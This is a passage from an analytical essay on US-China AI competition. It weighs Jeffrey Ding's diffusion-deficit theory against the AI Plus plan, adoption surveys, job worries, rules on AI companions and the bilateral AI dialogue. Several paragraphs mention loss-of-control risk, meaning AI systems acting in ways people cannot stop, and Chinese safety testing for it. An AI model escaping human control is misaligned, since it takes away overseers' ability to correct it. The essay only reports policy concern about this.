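He found a similar American lead in cooperation between universities and companies. From 2015 to 2019, the United States produced more than twice as many AI papers with both university and company authors as China did.

Ding thinks China's government has favoured research over broad education. In 2018 it spent a smaller share of national income on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share on research. Officials can order research spending and see it happen, while better schooling takes years to show results. The education ministry did approve an undergraduate major in AI in 2018, but Ding told the commission it was too early to judge the results. Students starting a four-year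 degree that autumn would have graduated in 2022, after the period his university count covers.

In CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025), released the same day as the Sinica episode, Ding therefore recommended that Washington favor "running fast" over restricting China's access to technology. He meant training more engineers in more places and helping small firms use AI. In his reply to the reviewers, he added that excluding Chinese students would be self-destructive because they widen America's pool of AI talent.

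### Mobile payments and high-speed rail

Ding accepts that China was quick to adopt mobile payments and early to adopt high-speed rail on a large scale. The Sinica interview also had a segment on China's successes in spreading technologies that are not general purpose, though Kuo does not name them in his notes.

Ding gave his reasons in the June 2023 interview. Few people in China had credit cards, so mobile payment had no established system to displace. The state paid for the railways. Both technologies also require little skill from their users, since a shopkeeper can accept a phone payment without hiring an engineer. Industrial software and robots, by contrast, require factories to build up experience with earlier generations of the equipment and to have skilled staff who can make it work.

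Ding's argument risks being circular. If every technology that China adopts quickly is then classed as not general purpose, no Chinese success could count against the theory. Ding avoids this to the extent that he says in advance what distinguishes general-purpose technologies, which is how much skill and reorganisation they require of users. By that test AI has uses of both kinds, since a chatbot on a phone spreads like mobile payment and a system that schedules production in a steelworks spreads like industrial software. Ding expected AI's main economic uses to follow the second pattern, so China's enormous numbers of chatbot users are little evidence for or against the deficit, while rapid adoption by its factories would be evidence against his theory.

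### Cheap open-weight models

Kuo's question about open source mattered because of an argument Ding had made in June 2023. Ding said then that open source speeds up diffusion, since outsiders find uses and faults, but that Chinese companies could not yet benefit from it. DeepSeek and its imitators changed that, and a small firm in a provincial city could now download a strong model and adapt it without paying a licence fee or sending its data to a supplier.

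Ding answered ECIPE by separating shallow adoption from what he and Erixon called intensive adoption. Shallow adoption, such as one employee trying out ChatGPT, doesn't change how a company works. Ding also dismissed Chinese hospitals' announcements that they had integrated DeepSeek as "really just a publicity stunt". On this view, a free model does little for a company that hasn't reorganized its work, just as a free electric motor would do little for a factory still full of shafts and belts.

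I would not push the comparison too far, because Ding holds that the main bottleneck is skill, and he told Erixon that open-source communities might help people acquire it. If they do, open-weight models ease the skill shortage as well as lowering the price. But American manufacturers can download the same Chinese models, so releasing them narrows the gap between the two countries only if Chinese firms gain more from them than American ones do. They might, if they could not otherwise afford or obtain the best closed models. Settling this would take evidence of changed work and higher output, not just hospital announcements or download counts. Such evidence was scarce in early 2025, before the AI Plus plan made adoption an explicit national goal.

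### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI system that does AI research can help build its successor, which could break the historical pattern Ding relies on. Electricity could not be put to work designing better dynamos. In each of his cases, the follower had time to catch up with or pass the inventor because being ahead did not itself help the inventor get further ahead.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's benefit from AI equals the capability of its models multiplied by the share of its economy that uses them. The leader's models double in capability every year, and the follower stays one year behind, so the leader's are always twice as good. If AI reaches 30 per cent of the leader's economy, the follower draws level by reaching 60 per cent of its own. This matches Ding's argument that wide adoption can make up for second place in invention. But if AI research speeds up until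 capability doubles every six months, a one-year delay makes the leader's models four times as good. The follower would then need to reach 120 per cent of its economy, which is impossible, because adoption stops at 100 per cent while the leader's advantage in capability can keep growing.

The follower could escape by copying faster, and open-weight releases are one way this happens. The assumption that benefits rise in step with capability is weaker. Ding would presumably say that a factory that has not reorganised to use an earlier model gains little more from one four times as good. The disagreement is then about whether AI can also do the reorganising.

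Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and its "self-replication" could drive its own diffusion. Ding does not address this question in his published reply. It matters a great deal to his measurements because he counts engineers who fit trained models to specific tasks. If models become able to do that job themselves, a country with few such engineers is no longer at much of a disadvantage, and the comparison of 159 universities to 29 no longer indicates who will adopt AI faster. The owners of the best models might then lead in diffusion as well as invention. The obstacles that never depended on engineers would remain, such as professions that stand to lose from the change and managers who won't rearrange their departments.

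Ding has also limited his theory in a way that bears on this objection. He told the congressional commission, and later the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023), that his argument concerns long-term economic growth and applies less to other sources of national power. He told the commission that measures of innovation may deserve priority when assessing military strength and control of supply chains. A government with a compounding lead in AI could use it in those areas, or in cyber operations, long before most of its economy had adopted the technology.

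## Adoption, safety and rivalry, mid-2025 to 2026

On 26 August 2025, five months after Ding's interview, the State Council made the spread of AI a national policy by releasing the AI Plus plan. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's economic planner, wrote the plan. The name means AI plus a sector, as in "AI plus manufacturing", and copies that of the 2015 "Internet Plus" plan.

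### The AI Plus plan

The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for a "penetration rate" of AI devices, agents and applications above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of the "intelligent economy". The newsletter Geopolitechs compared AI at 90 per cent adoption to electricity or the internet.

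It is unclear what the percentages measure. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan says he asked several people whether they apply to the six areas or to the whole economy, and got different answers. He thought the targets were borderline impossible to hit and also impossible to measure. Whether China hits them depends largely on what counts as a device. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could reach 90 per cent without any change in how its factories work.

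Sheehan thinks the signal matters more than the numbers. He describes such plans as "call and response," in which the leadership names a priority, officials respond because it helps their careers, and private investors follow because they expect to make money. After the 2017 AI plan, a branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on person-tracking software, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI fund. Many of these projects were wasteful, but Sheehan believes the 2015 and 2017 campaigns sped up the development of the industries they targeted.

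He doubted that the method would work again, mainly because much less money was available. Local governments had lost income from land sales, and government revenue had fallen from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 per cent in 2025. Investment in Chinese AI companies peaked in 2021 at about $25 billion in 974 deals. By early September 2025, investors had made 507 deals that year, worth only $5.7 billion, and the average deal had shrunk from about $26 million to $11 million. AI companies outside China had raised around $100 billion over the same period. Many Chinese investors also felt they had been hurt by the government's crackdown on technology companies and were reluctant to follow its lead.

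Adoption is also harder this time. Under Internet Plus, a restaurant or nail salon only had to join a platform to take orders and payments. Building a language model into a company's daily work takes skilled staff or a specialised start-up, and the start-ups were short of funds. The government can most easily mobilise state-owned companies, which are not known for technical talent.

Sheehan also set out the case for the plan. The richest cities still have money, and most of the AI companies are based there. The plan gives officials political cover for experiments, and some useful measures cost little. For example, judges may take the plan as a hint to let AI companies train on copyrighted works, and a new National Data Administration could open up public datasets.

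Sheehan leaned towards the pessimists, as did his Carnegie colleague Singer (2025) in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, subtitled "It Won't Work". Sheehan allowed that China might spread AI faster than the United States over five to ten years, but he would credit an economic recovery, cheaper integration and the tenacity of Chinese entrepreneurs rather than the plan. This makes his forecast hard to test, because neither fast nor slow adoption would refute it.

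Sheehan says he differs from Ding on the diffusion deficit, since he thinks China has done "a pretty amazing job" of using technology to move up global value chains over the past twenty years. Their views on AI are closer. Sheehan contrasts joining a payment platform with rebuilding a production process, much as Ding contrasts mobile payments with industrial software. They disagree more about what slows adoption. A recovery in tax revenue and venture capital would remove most of the obstacles Sheehan describes, but it would not by itself supply the engineers Ding thinks China lacks.

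### Evidence on adoption

In Sinica's *Seeking the Next DeepSeek* (2025), released on 4 June, Kuo had already asked Schaefer who was using generative AI in China. He interviewed her about her study of the generative AI tools in the CAC's registry, in which she broke the entries down by sector and region and separated state-backed tools from the rest. They talked about education and health care, and about underrepresented sectors.

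A registry entry shows that someone offers a tool, but not how many people use it or for what. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company uses only in-house, so a steelworks that schedules production with its own model doesn't have to register it. The registry is therefore weakest on the kind of adoption that matters most to Ding, which may partly explain why some sectors have few entries.

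Surveys come closer to measuring use. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* gives figures from two of them.

| Survey | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, March 2025 | respondents who use AI | 56% | 57% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | regular use for work | 25% | 15% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | use for both work and private purposes | 31% | 42% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

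(McKinsey's figures are for Greater China and North America.)

China probably doesn't lead in using AI at work, although the second row makes it look that way. In each region the second and third rows add up to the first, so the 25 per cent presumably leaves out people who also use AI privately. If we count everyone who uses it for work, the regions are level.

Microsoft estimates that about 26% of working-age Americans use AI, compared with 15% of working-age Chinese, although China has more users, roughly 150 million against 58 million. This fits a diffusion deficit, since the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller than the gap in adoption. But the survey counts users without distinguishing light use from heavy use, and China's lower income could again explain much of the difference.

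Selina Xu, who leads work on China and AI policy in the office of former Google head Eric Schmidt, told the Center for Humane Technology in December 2025 that China had outstripped the rest of the world in installing industrial robots over the past few years. This is evidence against Ding, at least for manufacturing, because he had listed slow adoption of robots among his signs of a deficit. A per-worker figure would be stronger evidence, since China has so many factories.

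In Differentiated Understanding's *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies*, recorded in spring 2026, Grace Shao argued that offices might be slower because many Chinese businesses have few documented processes and settle matters by personal understanding, which leaves an AI system little to work from. Sheehan agreed that large American companies have decades of structured data and business software. He had made the same point years earlier when disputing the idea that China's population gave it an advantage in data.

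On 5 October 2026 Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics recorded an interview for the podcast China Considered. According to the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Chorzempa doubted that China's lead in using AI is as large as people often suppose, and distinguished the race for the best models from the races for adoption at home and abroad. This claim is weaker than Ding's. It is also not fully independent of Ding, because Chorzempa cited a 2025 issue of ChinAI that called China's adoption of DeepSeek "shallow, narrow, and slow". Sheehan had cited the same issue in his case against AI Plus.

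The surveys modestly support Ding on individual use, but the evidence on robots goes against him. None of the surveys measures whether companies have reorganised their work and produce more as a result.

### Whether "rivalry" is the right word

Ding returned to Sinica with the panel that Duffy moderated on 3 April 2026. She opened by asking for a sentence or two on whether "rivalry" was the right frame. *The China Debate We're Not Having* (Kuo, 2026) records three doubts from Xu. The word implies that one side's gain is the other's loss, yet the United States might not be immune to a destabilising AI accident in China. Xu was also unsure whether either country had a definite end state in mind. And China may not be following Silicon Valley's strategy of building ever larger models with more computing power, whether by choice or because it lacks the chips.

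Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, accepted the word "rivalry" whether or not it describes the relationship accurately. One answer in Kuo's summary was that it is a rivalry because both sides believe it is. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, replied that "rivalry serves specific actors and specific interests." These positions can all be true, because if belief makes the two countries rivals, it is reasonable to ask who benefits from spreading that belief.

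The panel also discussed the difference between a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks, and what Ding calls a "diffusion marathon". In a sprint, the first country to reach AGI gets a decisive advantage, while in a marathon the advantage goes to the country that keeps putting the technology to use over decades. Xu's doubts are about which race China has entered, and Ding's phrase is about which race decides the outcome. China could be running the marathon and still lose if reaching AGI first turned out to matter more.

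AI Plus, a plan that doesn't mention AGI, is good evidence about China's choice. Sheehan told the Center for Humane Technology that American export controls had left China short of advanced chips. A government saving those chips for one giant project, he said, would not tell officials everywhere to use AI in hospitals and factories. He could not rule out a secret programme, but Xu thought smuggling enough chips for one would be hard to hide. Chinese companies may have different aims from the government, and DeepSeek's founder, for example, believes in AGI.

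### Jobs

Sheehan's own work turned to Chinese officials' fears about AI, and the biggest change was in their concern about jobs. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes two exercises in which about a dozen Chinese policy specialists ranked seven kinds of risk. The effect on jobs rose from sixth in early 2024 to second in early 2026, almost tied with misinformation. The groups were tiny, as Sheehan says, but official texts also showed more concern about jobs.

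Several of Sheehan's contacts traced the change to Wuhan. Baidu was introducing driverless taxis there in 2024 when a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. A couple of weeks later a Baidu taxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument spread across Chinese social media. One person told Sheehan that drivers had also paralysed the service by ordering rides and cancelling them, but Sheehan found no record of this.

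In the December 2025 interview, Xu recalled a government adviser who had gone to Wuhan and reported, by contrast, that taxi drivers there looked forward to shorter hours. She found such advisers strangely relaxed about unemployment. Sheehan replied that this had been true a year or two earlier but was changing.

The policies so far are mostly assessments and promises. AI Plus calls for studies of the risk to employment, and a voluntary national standard now gives guidance on how to do them. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised measures on AI and jobs. The most concrete step is a Beijing arbitration ruling that a company may not dismiss someone merely because AI can do the job. The arbitrators reasoned that adopting AI is the company's own decision, not an unforeseeable event. Semafor reported in May 2026 that a court had ruled the same way.

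Sheehan doubts that retraining can keep hundreds of millions of people ahead of AI, and notes that Xi has warned against "welfarism", which makes large payments to displaced workers less likely. He thinks the authorities may see the limits on dismissal as a way to buy time.

Lawfare calls the commitment to stable employment an "underappreciated constraint" on China's plans to spread AI, and Ding's comparison of training systems leaves it out. A company that cannot cut its wage bill has less reason to reorganise around AI, even if it has the engineers to do so.

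Worry about jobs has also blurred the regulators' roles. Sheehan told Shao that the leadership brought in the NDRC after ChatGPT to balance the CAC, which had focused on controlling content. The CAC has since become more accommodating to companies, while the NDRC is reportedly among the agencies most concerned about unemployment.

### AI companions

The CAC published draft rules on "anthropomorphic interactive AI" at the end of December 2025. They cover systems that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally, such as AI friends and partners. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) see the rules as a move beyond controlling online content. China had few publicised cases of harm, and its specialists often cited an American one, in which a mother sued Character.ai after her son's suicide.

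Under the draft, providers had to watch for signs of dependence, remind users after two hours to take a break, and let them leave at once. If a user clearly raised self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation. Singer and Sheehan cite Daum, the legal scholar from Kuo's 2023 episode, who objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The draft also barred systems from imitating an elderly user's relatives.

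The most burdensome clause required companies to get each user's separate consent before training a model on their conversations. Earlier standards had only let users opt out. Singer and Sheehan expected the CAC to soften or drop the consent requirement.

It was also unclear which products the rules covered, because almost any chatbot can have an emotional conversation. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write Chinese technical standards, proposed that the rules cover any conversation that meets at least two of three criteria: the system detects the user's emotions, those emotions affect its answers, and it replies in a structured empathetic style. This would regulate a kind of behaviour instead of a kind of product. It also follows a wider habit of keeping regulations general and leaving the definitions to technical standards.

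The CAC finalised the rules in spring 2026, and companies had until 15 July to comply. According to FDD's *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026), ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or restructured their companion features. The rules changed products, but it is too early to say whether users are better off. They are also in tension with AI Plus, which had encouraged the use of AI for "spiritual comfort and companionship" four months before the draft rules came out.

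### *Anquan* and loss of control

Concern about more extreme risks is harder to measure, partly because of the word *anquan*. In Washington, "AI safety" usually refers to a particular community that worries about catastrophic harm from very capable systems. *Anquan* is broader. It can mean protection from political threats or from accidents, and *wangluo anquan* means cybersecurity. Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" each time, and their choice can make a sentence about hacking read as if it were about runaway AI.

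Sheehan warned Shao against assuming that every use of *anquan* refers to AI safety in the American sense. Some do, and readers can better identify them by checking whether the text describes a specific danger and what anyone must do about it.

By that standard, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which bodies under the CAC issued in September 2025, shows a real change in attention. Sheehan found that it discusses catastrophic risks more often and with more sophistication than the first version did a year earlier. The first version said vaguely that AI would change "traditional views on employment", while the second predicts a significant decline in demand for traditional labour. It also names dependence on AI companions as a risk, which the companion rules then addressed. It considers open-weight models too, mainly because a flaw in one could spread to every product built on it.

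The framework has not led to binding safeguards against loss of control, meaning AI systems acting in ways people cannot stop. In spring 2026 Sheehan was fairly confident that Chinese companies tested for such dangers much less intensively than OpenAI or Anthropic. He thought this was normal for countries and companies that see themselves as behind, since they expect others to meet the danger first. If he is right, Chinese concern should grow as Chinese models improve.

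Agents have made the question more immediate. Sheehan said he had expected them to hit more obstacles online than they did. OpenClaw, an agent that became a craze in China in early 2026, caused so much anxiety that a state newspaper said anxiety about AI must be "controllable" too. In *Is China Getting Worried About AI?*, Chan (2026) interviewed Sheehan that May. They discussed agents, jobs, political control, and the shift in Beijing's strategy from control to deployment and then to broader regulation.

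### Xi's speech and Kimi K3

In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. Kuo discussed Xi's speech with Sacks and Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, in the Sinica episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech*. Kuo considered the speech by far Xi's most extensive public statement on AI. In it, Xi acknowledged the United States as the birthplace of AI, announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, and called for China to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control."

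That phrase is more specific than *anquan* and came from the top leadership, but it doesn't specify who must do what. The guests discussed how China's safety specialists had shifted their focus from bias and deepfakes towards loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. They also discussed the many meanings of *kekong*, "controllable", in Chinese technology policy. They had no settled answer on which agency is responsible for AI safety in either country.

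The same week, Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3. In the company's own tests, the model came close to the leading American models on several coding and agent tasks without beating them across the board. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In its notes, Sinica calls it the fourth arguably frontier-class Chinese release in a month.

American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, accepts that distillation explains part of China's progress but thinks the gap is now too narrow for it to explain everything. Chan says Chinese models have about 90 per cent of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the cost.

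Kimi K3 is evidence about China's ability to invent, so it doesn't weaken the case for a diffusion deficit. Better models would widen the deficit if adoption stayed the same. Open weights also help users outside China. According to a report mentioned in the Sinica episode, about 80 per cent of the companies backed by the American investor Andreessen Horowitz run on Chinese open models. Start-ups aren't typical of the American economy, but it benefits from any productivity they gain.

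In July the Trump administration was reportedly considering how to shut such models out of the United States. The options included trade blacklists for the developers, an executive order and supply-chain security powers. Sinica's guests explained why none of these fits the problem. One difficulty is that a published model is a file anyone can copy, so a ban would mostly restrain American companies that obey it. The investor David Sacks, a member of Trump's circle, also opposed restrictions and attacked the "closed lab duopoly".

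Beijing also faces a choice about openness. Sheehan read the one line on open source in Xi's speech as restating existing policy. When Alibaba began keeping some of its best models closed, he saw it as a business decision, because models cost a lot to build and earn little when given away.

### The US–China dialogue

Sheehan has very low expectations of a binding agreement between the two governments. He proposes instead "AI safety in parallel", in which each country regulates AI for its own reasons and their specialists meet to compare risks and share methods that work. Neither side has to trust the other's promises. In his experience, a detailed conversation soon shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a problem or is repeating slogans.

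Xu was more hopeful about cooperation. She had observed talks in Shanghai where leading Chinese and Western scientists readily agreed on dangers such as loss of control. But the scientists don't run the companies that build AI systems, and competition gives those companies reasons to take risks.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to new talks on AI, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 26 September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two sides would establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November.

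The American side called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), while Xinhua called it a dialogue on AI. The difference recalls Xu's point that the two countries may not be aiming for the same thing. The incident channel is the more practical result, and it is close to what Sheehan had in mind, because each government can ask the other what has happened without either side having to give up a model or accept inspections. Its value depends on whether officials use it early in an incident, when they know least and have the most reason to keep quiet.
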